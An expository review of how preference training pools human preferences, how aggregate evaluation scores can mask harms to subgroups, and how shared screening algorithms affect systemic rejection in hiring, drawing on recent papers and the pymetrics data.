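Post-training may be one reason simulated people agree too much, because it usually pools many people's preferences into a single training signal. Pooling causes a similar problem in testing, where an overall score can improve while a model gets worse for one group.

### How choices become a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training, raters see two answers to a prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model but relies on the same formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

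P(A chosen over B) = exp(*r*_A) / (exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B))

Here *r*_A and *r*_B are the rewards of the two answers. Solving for the gap between them gives

*r*_A − *r*_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

If 60% of choices favour A, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But very different populations can produce that 60%. They would differ only if the same raters compared the same answers a second time:

| Population | Choices for A | Raters who choose the same answer twice |
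|---|---|---|
| 60% always prefer A, 40% always prefer B | 60% | 100% |
| Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 60% | 52% |
| 20% always prefer A, 80% have no preference and guess | 60% | 60% |

A model that maximizes the reward gives A to everyone. In the first population, 40% of people then always get an answer they dislike, while in the third, nobody minds. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that standard reward modelling assumes something like the second population, because it treats disagreement as random variation around one shared preference.

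In practice, developers also penalize the model for moving far from its starting point. The model that scores best under this penalty multiplies its original odds of giving A over B by exp(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, a model that started at even odds would give A 60% of the time, as often as the raters chose it. With β at 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the odds rise by a factor of 58 and the model gives A about 98% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this concentration on a few highly rewarded answers "preference collapse".

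### What pooled choices can't show

A 2026 position paper, *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, argues that more data can't solve this problem. When groups have conflicting preferences, no number of pooled pairwise choices can determine both how large the groups are and what each one wants. Statisticians call such quantities unidentifiable.

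The paper demonstrates the consequences with simulated data in which two groups had opposite preferences about five attributes of an answer. The reward model fitted to their pooled choices gave the attributes almost no weight, because the preferences cancelled out. Its mean squared error was 0.008 for the pooled choices but 0.06 to 0.07 within the groups. In a further test, the ratio of within-group error to pooled error rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the groups became more different. The groups were designed to conflict, so these figures show how large the problem can get without measuring its size in real training data.

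Pooled choices do contain some clues when raters compare more than two answers. Suppose that 60% of people always rank A over B over C, and the other 40% always rank them in reverse. A then wins 60% of its comparisons with B, and B wins 60% of its comparisons with C. Under a single Bradley–Terry reward, the reward gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so A should beat C 69% of the time. It wins only 60%, so a developer can see that a single reward doesn't fit.

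The misfit doesn't prove there are two groups, because everyone could have the same inconsistent tastes. To infer the groups, the developer has to assume something about how individuals choose, for example that each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) studies whether exact pooled probabilities are enough to recover the groups under such assumptions. The position paper's claim is therefore strongest when developers know little about how people choose.

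Forced choices also hide people who have no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that anonymous two-way choices can't separate real disagreement from choices made only because the form required one. A better statistical method doesn't help, because the data lacks this information. Letting raters answer "no preference" would at least distinguish the third population in the table from the other two. The paper doesn't claim that all lasting disagreement deserves respect as a difference in values.

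### A voting rule that ignores strength of preference

Pooling also raises the question of how much weight each person's preference gets. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that a rater chooses it over another answer. The proof assumes that raters compare all pairs of answers equally often and that the reward model can fit any set of scores.

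Borda count does not account for how strongly people feel. In an example from the paper, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users are well off and each lose 1 point of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20% each gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant benefits users by 3.2 points on average, but 80% of choices favour an answer that omits it. The fitted reward is therefore 1.39 lower for an answer that mentions the grant, and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

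Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average value of an answer from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Comparisons still rank answers correctly in some cases, such as when disagreement about every answer has the same random pattern. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that it isn't clear whether standard preference training satisfies diverse users even on average.

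Giving more weight to strong preferences risks serving whoever holds the most extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn against, and people could exaggerate to get their way. But Borda count can reward dishonesty too, since voters sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

An answer that nobody likes best can also decide which of two other answers wins. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally large groups. One values answer X at 6 and answer Y at 1, while the other values them at 3 and 9. Y narrowly beats X in a direct comparison. The paper then adds answer Z, which both groups value at 2. X beats Z 86% of the time but Y beats it only 63% of the time, so X now ranks first.

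### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to record which choices came from the same person. Repeated choices from each person would distinguish all three populations in the table above. A ranking of three answers also helps, because it contains three linked choices from one rater. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2024) shows that when each rater provides only limited data, rankings of three or more answers are enough to identify hidden types of preference, but two-way choices are not.

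The same paper proposes a method that alternates between estimating each rater's type and training a separate model for each type. If the developer doesn't know a user's type, the method combines the models to minimize the largest regret, which is the loss a type suffers compared with having its own model. The method requires more work from raters than standard training does, and the developer has to train several models. Keeping track of raters also raises privacy concerns.

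Even when developers know what each group wants, they must decide how a shared model should combine those preferences. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) first estimates each group's preferences, then lets the developer choose a rule for combining them, such as maximizing the average benefit or protecting the worst-off group. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead aims for a model whose answers reflect opinions in proportion to how common they are in the population.

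However, answering in proportion to people's preferences can satisfy fewer users. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, a model that always gives A satisfies 60% of them. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, without knowing who is asking, satisfies 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but people who prefer B get it 40% of the time instead of never.

#### Rewards with a spread

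A distributional reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this idea on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They pooled the choices without giving the model the instruction each rater had followed, then measured how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves. The share was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the pooled data. Developers can therefore use a low share as a sign that raters were using different standards.

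The spread also helps avoid harmful answers. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. When Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by the low end of its range, the figure fell to 13% for their best version, while accuracy at judging helpfulness dropped from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without this cautious scoring, both distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the standard one.

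Such caution would protect only some minorities. It would lower the score of an answer that a few people find deeply offensive, because their reactions form the low end of the range. It wouldn't help low-income students in the Pell Grant example, where the low end is the majority's mild annoyance.

#### Personalization

Another 2026 position paper, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for giving up the single reward so that each person gets the answers they prefer. It also warns that personalized models could manipulate users, trap them in filter bubbles or lock them into their existing values.

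Studies have already measured some drawbacks of personalization. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) compared eight personalization methods on three datasets. Performance differed by up to 36% between methods when users strongly disagreed, and personalization made models up to 20% less aligned on safety. In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025), even the strongest models, including GPT-4.1, got wrong about 5% of the questions they had answered correctly without personalization. Smaller models could get more than 20% wrong.

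Developers also have few choices from each user to learn from, the problem that *FaST* (2025) addresses. One compromise is PAL, a method that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reviews. It learns a few dimensions of preference from everyone's choices, then uses those dimensions to learn a reward for each user or subgroup.

### Preference training and conceptual diversity

If preference training pools people into one, simulated people should disagree less after it. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested this with pairs of open models, where only one model in each pair had preference training. They measured conceptual diversity, which is how differently individuals understand the same concept.

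A varied set of answers is not enough to show such diversity. If everyone is equally unsure what colour goes with "obligation", their answers will differ even though they all have the same idea of the word. Murthy and colleagues therefore asked for the colour of each of 199 words twice from each of 150 simulated people. They compared the variation within individuals with the variation between them:

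*d* = average of |variation within − variation between| / √2

*d* is 0 when everyone shares the same uncertain idea, because the two kinds of variation are then equal, and it is large when individuals are consistent but disagree with each other. For real people it was 15.82, and no model reached that level. Preference-trained models scored 0.495 lower on average than their counterparts. This difference was statistically significant but small compared with the human figure.

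In a second experiment, people and language models judged which of two things was more similar to a third, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model estimated the probability that the answers came from people with more than one concept of each word. Among real people, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. It was much lower for most language models, and few had a higher probability for politicians than for animals. Preference training lowered the probability by 0.079 on average.

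The Gemma models were an exception to this effect in some conditions, and all the models were small, with 7 billion parameters. Four of the five preference-trained models had learned from preferences generated by AI. The fifth, Llama-Chat, had learned from human preferences, but Murthy and colleagues excluded the version without preference training because it gave too many invalid answers. The study is therefore mainly evidence about AI feedback. It also doesn't show whether pooling caused the loss, since strong optimization towards any reward can make answers less varied.

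Varying the prompts did not solve the problem. Putting irrelevant or scrambled text before the question increased the diversity of answers more than describing a person did, which suggests that much of the added diversity was noise.

### Simpson's paradox and masking

Pooling can also give the wrong answer about which model is better. Suppose that a company compares two models using its logs of real conversations and counts how often each gave a safe response:

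| | English prompts | Prompts in other languages | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 810 of 900 (90%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 860 of 1,000 (86%) |
| Model B | 460 of 500 (92%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 760 of 1,000 (76%) |

Model B is safer in both groups but looks ten points worse overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. It happens here because both models do worse on prompts in other languages, and Model B received far more of them.

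The company can correct this by giving both models the same mix of prompts. If 90% of prompts were in English, Model A would score 86% and Model B 88.8%. With an even split, the scores would be 70% and 76%. Model B scores higher whatever the mix, though the size of its lead varies.

For the same reason, the reversal can't happen on a fixed test set, where every model answers the same questions. If one model does better than another in every group, it also does better on any average that weights the groups the same way for both.

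On a fixed test set, an overall gain can hide a loss for one group, which is called masking. Suppose an earlier version of Model A was safe on 80% of the 900 English prompts and 80% of the 100 prompts in other languages. On the same prompts, the new version is safe on 90% of the English ones and 50% of the others. Its overall score rises from 80% to 86%, although it has become much less safe for people who don't write in English.

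### Evidence of masking

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) found masking after using DPO to train three models to be less biased about gender. The training questions came from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. Half of BBQ's questions give enough information to answer, and the other half are deliberately ambiguous. For example, an ambiguous question might ask which of two teachers is bad when nothing suggests that either is, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

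After the training, overall accuracy rose in all three models for every characteristic tested, including age, religion and disability. But accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell in all three. These are the changes for physical appearance, in percentage points:

| Model | All questions | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +6.5 | +25.1 | −11.0 |
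| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.0 | +20.3 | −14.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.2 | +8.8 | −2.4 |

Paraschou and colleagues use the term "bias spillover" for harm to characteristics that the training did not target. In their overall results, large gains on clear questions outweigh losses on ambiguous ones and so hide them. This is masking, although they describe it as Simpson's paradox.

Part of Mistral's drop in accuracy comes from leaving out responses in the wrong format, which were more common before the training. Counting those responses as wrong reduces the drop from 11.0 to about 7.6 points. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish stereotyped answers from other wrong ones. The models clearly guessed more often about people's appearance when they lacked information, but the guesses did not necessarily follow stereotypes.

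The evidence is weaker in *MTPA* (Tehenan, Chamoun and Vlachos, 2025), a benchmark built from three large social surveys with more than 200,000 respondents. It gives a model a description of a real respondent and has the model answer existing tests as that person. Tehenan and colleagues claim this reveals "hidden pockets" of poor factual accuracy that average scores conceal.

Most of the gaps in their results are small. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, GPT-5 scored between 0.84 and 0.89 for personas from ten countries, and GPT-4o between 0.79 and 0.80. Differences between men and women were at most 0.01 for three of the four models. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had scores that varied widely by country, from 0.34 for Morocco to 0.56 for Kenya. But GPT-5 scored highest for Morocco, so the results don't identify a group for which models generally score worse.

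Tehenan and colleagues report no confidence intervals or significance tests. The test may have used as few as ten questions, because the scores without a persona were all multiples of 0.1 (0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9) and the country scores would fit about 100 answers per country. If ten countries all had the same true accuracy as GPT-5, with 100 independent answers each, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.11 between the highest and lowest scores. The gap would be smaller if every country got the same questions, but then the results might not hold for other questions.

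The design also does not test how well a model serves a diverse public. A model answering as a Kenyan may give a wrong answer because it is portraying that person, while a Kenyan user who asks the same question would want the truth. MTPA offers a useful way to break down scores by group, but its results so far are poor evidence of masking.

### False alarms in small groups

Critics of testing many small groups object that some groups will seem to fare worse by chance. At the usual significance level, a tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm for each group. With 20 independent groups and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A tester who tries enough combinations of age, religion and region will nearly always find a group that seems to fare worse.

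The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the risk of any false alarm at or below 5%. Paraschou and colleagues don't mention correcting for multiple tests. They report 33 *p*-values for ambiguous questions, so the corrected threshold would be 0.05/33, or about 0.0015. The declines for physical appearance remain significant in all three models, each with a *p*-value below 0.001, but Llama's declines for sexual orientation (0.003) and disability (0.011) do not.

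The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported results, usually to 5%. The tester sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at or below 0.05 × *k*/33, where *k* is its position in the list. That result and all those before it count as findings. Under this rule, Llama's declines for sexual orientation and disability both count.

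Neither correction can fix wrong *p*-values, and at least one in the study is wrong. The value for Qwen on gender questions is 1.611, but a probability can't exceed 1. The declines for physical appearance in Mistral and Llama are large enough that this matters little, but Qwen's smaller decline is worth rechecking.

Another way to check for false alarms is to shuffle the group labels. In *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, Berber and Oğuztüzün trained a model on the pooled preferences of 5,000 simulated people and found that the more educated ones benefited more when the prompt concerned social problems. They then shuffled the education labels 1,000 times, and no shuffle produced an effect as large.

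The real effect was still tiny, at 0.0019 on a scale from 0 to 1 for each step in education. With tens of thousands of scores, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so testers need to report the size of a difference as well as its significance. The people and their preferences were also simulated, and a language model judged the benefit.

Corrections also make real harm easier to miss. Suppose a model is safe on 80% of prompts from a group, and a tester checks a new version with 100 different prompts from the same group. The safe share must fall by about 12 points to be significant in a single test, or about 19 points with a Bonferroni correction for 20 groups. A ten-point fall would usually go unnoticed. Using the same prompts for both versions makes a fall easier to detect because differences between prompts add less noise.

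A tester can reduce this trade-off by choosing a few important groups in advance and collecting more data on them. In a broader search, it makes sense to treat the first results as leads and retest any groups with suspicious results using new prompts. Multilevel models, like the one Wang and Gelman used for US states, also reduce false alarms by pulling estimates for small groups towards the overall pattern, but this can hide a real difference in a small group. *SHARP* compares models with similar caution, sorting them into tiers of risk where the data can't support an exact ranking.

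## What happens when many employers screen with similar models

Breaking down a model's results by group can show whether that model treats some groups worse. It can't show what happens to a person who applies to several employers, because that depends on several decisions about the same person. Suppose that ten employers each reject half of their applicants, and that everyone applies to all ten. An auditor who checks one employer at a time finds a rejection rate of 50% every time. But the share of applicants whom all ten reject depends on how the decisions are related:

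| How the employers decide | Each employer's rejection rate | Applicants whom all ten reject |
|---|---|---|
| Each tosses a coin for every applicant | 50% | 0.1% |
| Each rejects 80% of weak applicants and 20% of strong ones | 50% | 5.4% |
| All use the same model | 50% | 50% |

The 0.1% is ten 0.5s multiplied together. In the middle row, half of the applicants are weak, and the employers still decide separately. All ten reject the same applicant over 50 times as often as the coin tossers do, only because each employer has some ability to recognise weak applicants.

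Systemic rejection, which some papers call systemic exclusion, occurs when every employer a person applies to rejects them. It could become more common under monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models. To measure whether it does, a tester has to link decisions about the same person across employers, and no single employer has the data for that. The tester then compares the rate of systemic rejection with an independence baseline, the rate that would result if the decisions were unrelated, as in the top row.

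### Why employers might choose the same algorithm

The formal study of monoculture in hiring began with *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021) by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. In their model, two firms, in random order, each hire one candidate. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own method or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that both firms can have good reason to choose the algorithm even though they would hire better people on average if neither did.

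For example, suppose that one of three candidates is excellent and the other two are equally poor. The algorithm ranks the excellent candidate first 80% of the time, second 10% of the time and last 10% of the time. A firm's own method ranks the excellent candidate first only two thirds of the time, and second or last one sixth of the time each. These are a firm's chances of hiring the excellent candidate:

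| | Other firm uses its own method | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own method | 46% | 41% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 54% | 45% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both choose it. The chance that one of them hires the excellent candidate is then 90%, compared with 92% if both had used their own methods. When the shared algorithm ranks the excellent candidate last, both firms make the same mistake, whereas two separate methods rarely fail together. The chance is highest, at 95%, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its own method.

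The loss is small in this example, and under certain conditions there is a limit to how large it can get. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when each firm chooses the best method for itself, the candidates hired are worth at least half as much in total as under the best combination of methods. The result holds for any number of firms, but half is a weak guarantee. The result also requires, roughly, that every method is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. A systematic bias against good candidates can break this condition, and in the worst cases the loss then has no limit.

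### How often language models make the same mistakes

Employers could avoid monoculture by using different language models, if those models made unrelated mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

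| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often than others. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Employers who buy from several developers may therefore get less variety as models improve.

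Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) showed how much the choice of baseline matters by reanalysing the same two collections with one that accounts for each question's difficulty. Nikhil Garg also worked on the earlier study.

To see why difficulty matters, suppose that two unrelated models each get 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right, and that half of the questions are easy. Both models have an accuracy of 60%. A tester who knew only this would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 52% of the questions (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). But the actual figure is 82% for easy questions and 58% for hard ones, or 70% overall. The tester would find 18 points of excess agreement even though the models are unrelated.

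Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the probability that model *j* gets item *i* right is

P(right) = Φ(*a*ᵢθⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy the item is, *a*ᵢ is how strongly the item separates able models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The method treated every answer option as a separate item, so it could also account for which wrong options are tempting. With this baseline, the excess correlation between models shrank greatly, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

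However, the method can't observe difficulty directly. It estimates difficulty from how many models fail, so if all the models fail a question because of a shared flaw, it records the question as hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by analysing only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common. The correlations between those models almost disappeared, then grew again as the researchers added models from other companies. HELM's models might therefore be nearly independent, or so alike that the method can't detect their similarity. The researchers also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement, so how much monoculture a study finds always depends on which causes of agreement the tester chooses not to count as monoculture.

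In hiring, the applicant's quality takes the place of difficulty. If every model underrates older applicants, a baseline estimated from the models' own decisions will treat older applicants as weaker. To separate agreement on merit from shared bias, researchers therefore need outside information, such as an independent assessment of each applicant or an experiment that changes only the applicant's age. They can count the people whom every employer rejects without a baseline, and need one only to explain the count.

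Kim and colleagues also counted the applicants who got no interview in a simulated labour market. They had 20 models from five companies rate 60 real résumés for 30 real job descriptions. In each simulation, all firms had the same vacancy and interviewed the quarter of applicants their model rated highest. When 20 firms used randomly selected models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. If they had all used one model, 75% would have got none, because every firm would have interviewed the same quarter.

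Using different models therefore helped a great deal, but it still left out far more people than independent decisions would have. Every firm was filling the same job, so some of these people were probably unsuitable for it, and the 20% is not an estimate of how many people the models treated unfairly.

### Agreement on merit and shared bias

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, separated the two with an experiment on ten open models from different developers, with between 14 and 35 billion parameters. They tested each model before and after post-training. Every prompt contained a vacancy and two applicant profiles for the same occupation, generated from real labour-market data. The model had to choose whom to interview.

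The researchers made eight versions of one of the two profiles. They changed only the name, to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and the graduation year, to suggest an age of 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. Each model judged each version 20 times, ten with the altered profile listed first and ten with it second. With ten pairs of profiles for each of 76 occupations, this gave 121,600 decisions per model.

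The callback rate is the share of the 20 trials in which the model chose the altered profile. Bone and colleagues counted a profile as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models gave it a callback rate below 50%. This is slightly looser than requiring all ten models to reject it. If each model independently rejected half of the profiles, about 1.1% of profiles would meet the definition.

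| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| All profiles | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least excluded group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

To find out why exclusion rose, the researchers averaged each profile's callback rate over its eight versions. Averaging removes the effect of name and age, so the correlation between two models' averages shows how much they agree for other reasons. They also subtracted the callback rate for the young White man's version from the rate for each of the others. These differences isolate the effect of name and age, so their correlation between two models shows how much bias the models share. Post-training raised the correlation between averages by 0.38 and the correlation between differences by 0.09, so most of the increase in exclusion didn't come from shared demographic bias.

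Bone and colleagues think it came mainly from better judgement of qualifications. How well applicants' job titles, degrees and skills matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variance in callback rates before post-training and 16.5% after. The increase supports their explanation, but most of the variance remains unexplained. The models could also agree on details that are weak evidence of merit, such as the name of a university.

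The low exclusion rate before post-training may reflect poor screening. The callback rates of some base models hardly depended on qualifications, and models that choose almost at random will rarely reject the same applicants. An employer would not want to reduce systemic rejection by using a model that screens so poorly.

The 17.3% rate also depends heavily on the design. All ten models compared a profile with the same single rival, so if they all judged perfectly, about half of the profiles would be excluded. In a real market, an applicant faces different rivals at each employer. When the post-trained models instead rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion rates ranged from 47% to 55% across groups. Exclusion rose after post-training in both designs, and this increase is a more reliable finding than the exclusion rate in either design.

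#### The effect of age

Differences between groups can only come from the names and graduation years, because the qualifications were identical. Age had the largest effect. After post-training, the average exclusion rate was 20.1% for the older versions and 14.5% for the younger ones. All ten post-trained models favoured the younger versions, by 1 to 13 percentage points. Post-training increased this preference in eight of the ten, and by 3.6 points on average. Most models slightly favoured Black and female applicants, but post-training had no consistent effect on these preferences.

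Whether post-training made exclusion more unequal depends on whether inequality is measured as a difference or a ratio. Bone and colleagues conclude that it did, and the gap between the most and least excluded groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points. But because exclusion rose for everyone, the ratio of their exclusion rates fell from 2.9 to 1.8. The preference for younger applicants grew by either measure.

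The researchers could also compare versions of one model, Olmo 3, saved at different stages of post-training. The penalty for older applicants grew from 5 to 10 points during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The penalty barely changed during preference training, so pooled preferences do not seem to be the cause in this model.

Part of the penalty may come from the short profiles, which gave one job title and no employment history. A person who graduated 30 years ago and has the same title as a recent graduate may seem to have progressed slowly. Even if so, older applicants would be at the same disadvantage.

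### Field evidence from four million applications

The best field evidence comes from screening algorithms that are not language models. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, a company that builds such algorithms. The data cover almost 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

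Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 online games, which are supposed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains an algorithm to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random players in its database. The algorithm scores each applicant from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 means "do not recommend", which usually ends the application. On average, about 42% of applicants to a position get this result.

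#### The four-fifths rule

US regulators use the four-fifths rule to look for adverse impact, a disadvantage for one group that may justify an investigation. A selection process fails the rule if it selects a group at less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all the pymetrics data, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result.

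However, regulators wrote the rule for individual employers and jobs. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found adverse impact that pooled scores had again masked. Among positions with enough data, 17.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants, or 10.6% after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests. These positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. After correction, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact against Asian applicants, and those positions received about 15% of all applications from Asian applicants.

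Chance is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the same corrected tests found adverse impact against White applicants in only 0.5% of positions and against Hispanic applicants in 0.8%. The tests covered only positions with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race, and most applicants did not state it. Adverse impact doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, since a selection method can be legal if the job requires it.

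#### People whom every algorithm rejects

Testing each position separately doesn't show whether the same people fail everywhere. The pymetrics data can show this because each applicant has an identification number, and more than 500,000 people applied to at least two positions. Of those who applied to four, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. That 4% is only about 21 people, because 522 people applied to exactly ten positions.

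As a baseline, Bommasani and colleagues considered a different, randomly chosen applicant for each of the same positions and calculated how often all of these applicants would be rejected. This keeps each position's rejection rate but removes any connection between the decisions. The observed rate was above the baseline for every number of applications.

The 4% may be somewhat inflated, because people who keep failing have more reason to keep applying. In a simulation that avoids this problem, the researchers sampled applicants at random and had pymetrics score them with its other algorithms, which gave results for 939 people and 495 algorithms. Nobody failed all of the algorithms, and the least successful person passed 52.

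Nobody applies for 495 jobs, though, so the researchers also limited each person to positions that shared applicants with the ones that person had actually applied to. People then had to apply to 25 positions before the share with no recommendation fell below 0.1%, compared with ten under the independence baseline. They therefore needed two and a half times as many applications to be almost sure of reaching a human recruiter, although the algorithms didn't shut anyone out of every job.

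This excess could come from shared flaws in the algorithms or from real differences between applicants. The baseline ignores those differences, so results would exceed it even if employers screened separately and fairly, as in the middle row of this section's first table. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of applicants' quality.

Bommasani and colleagues compare their data with an earlier experiment, in which Patrick Kline and other economists sent about 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, systemic rejection matched the independence baseline. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess systemic rejection in their own data may be distinctive to centralized algorithmic screening. The comparison is weak evidence for this because Kline and colleagues designed the résumés to be equally appealing,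 so even employers who agreed completely about merit would have had little reason to reject the same applicants.

The pymetrics data contain one clear reason, besides merit, for an applicant's scores to be correlated across employers. The company stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for any application within the next 330 days. A person who plays badly because of a headache may therefore get poor scores from many employers for almost a year, even if each employer's algorithm is different. Some employers also used the same algorithm, but few people in the data applied to two employers that shared one.

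### The case for monoculture

Most research on monoculture treats systemic rejection as a harm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the philosopher Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan, who helped start that research, argue that the concern is mostly mistaken. They argue that a shared algorithm doesn't leave more people without work. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be jobless whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. A firm that loses its first choice to a competitor hires the next person on its list, so rejection by one firm need not mean rejection by all.

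In their second simulation, Kim and colleagues gave 30 firms one job each and had 60 applicants compete for them, so the same number of people went without a job however the firms chose. Applicants who found a job got one they liked more, on average, when all the firms used the same model. The applicants the model rated highest received several offers and could choose among them.

A shared model also reduced the advantage of people with time to apply widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to find a job when firms had random preferences, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model.

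The argument is strong for jobs, since there is little reason to think that using more algorithms creates more jobs. It is weaker where supply is not fixed. If all banks use the same credit score and lend to everyone above a cut-off, the people below it get no loan, no matter how many other applicants have already received one.

#### Chances and human attention

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who worked on the pymetrics study, argues that applicants whom an algorithm screens out never had a chance, because no human considered them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that these applicants had a chance before they applied, and that human attention is worth little if it doesn't lead to a job. They accept that an interview can provide practice and encouragement.

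A related objection is that one algorithm makes each person's success either certain or impossible, while several algorithms give most people some chance. But a shared algorithm can include randomness, and several fixed algorithms also give certain results once the order in which firms hire is set. Intermediate chances also aren't always fairer. If one candidate deserved a 90% chance and another 10%, hiring the first would come closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

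#### Who is left out

Even if the number of jobless people stays the same, a shared algorithm could leave out a whole social group. Hedden and Raghavan show that several different algorithms can also leave out a group, even if none of them ranks it last. Suppose firm 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C and firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. Firm 1 hires A, firm 2 hires C, and B has no job despite being second on both lists. If we know nothing about the algorithms' biases, every group is equally likely to be left out under either system.

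In the experiment by Bone and colleagues, all ten post-trained models favoured younger applicants. Employers who switched from one of these models to a mixture of all ten would still put older people at a disadvantage. Using a variety of models protects a group only if some of the available models treat it better. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when all decisions come from one algorithm.

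The same people might also be left out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a good algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work, and that using several algorithms doesn't guarantee that different people are left out each year. If both firms in the example reversed their rankings the next year, B would be jobless again. With one shared ranking of A, B, C, a reversal would give C a job and leave A out. Their reply depends on the algorithms having up-to-date inputs, but pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days.

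#### Effort and manipulation

A single algorithm could also make effort less worthwhile, since an applicant who learns from one rejection can't try again with a different evaluator. Hedden and Raghavan answer that people can still improve the qualifications that a sensible algorithm considers, and that being able to try many evaluators tends to favour people with more money and time.

The opposite worry is that everyone will learn to manipulate the one score that matters. Hedden and Raghavan agree that a simple shared algorithm could encourage this, but several algorithms can too, because an applicant may gain more by learning to score well on one firm's algorithm than by becoming slightly better at everything.

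#### What several algorithms know together

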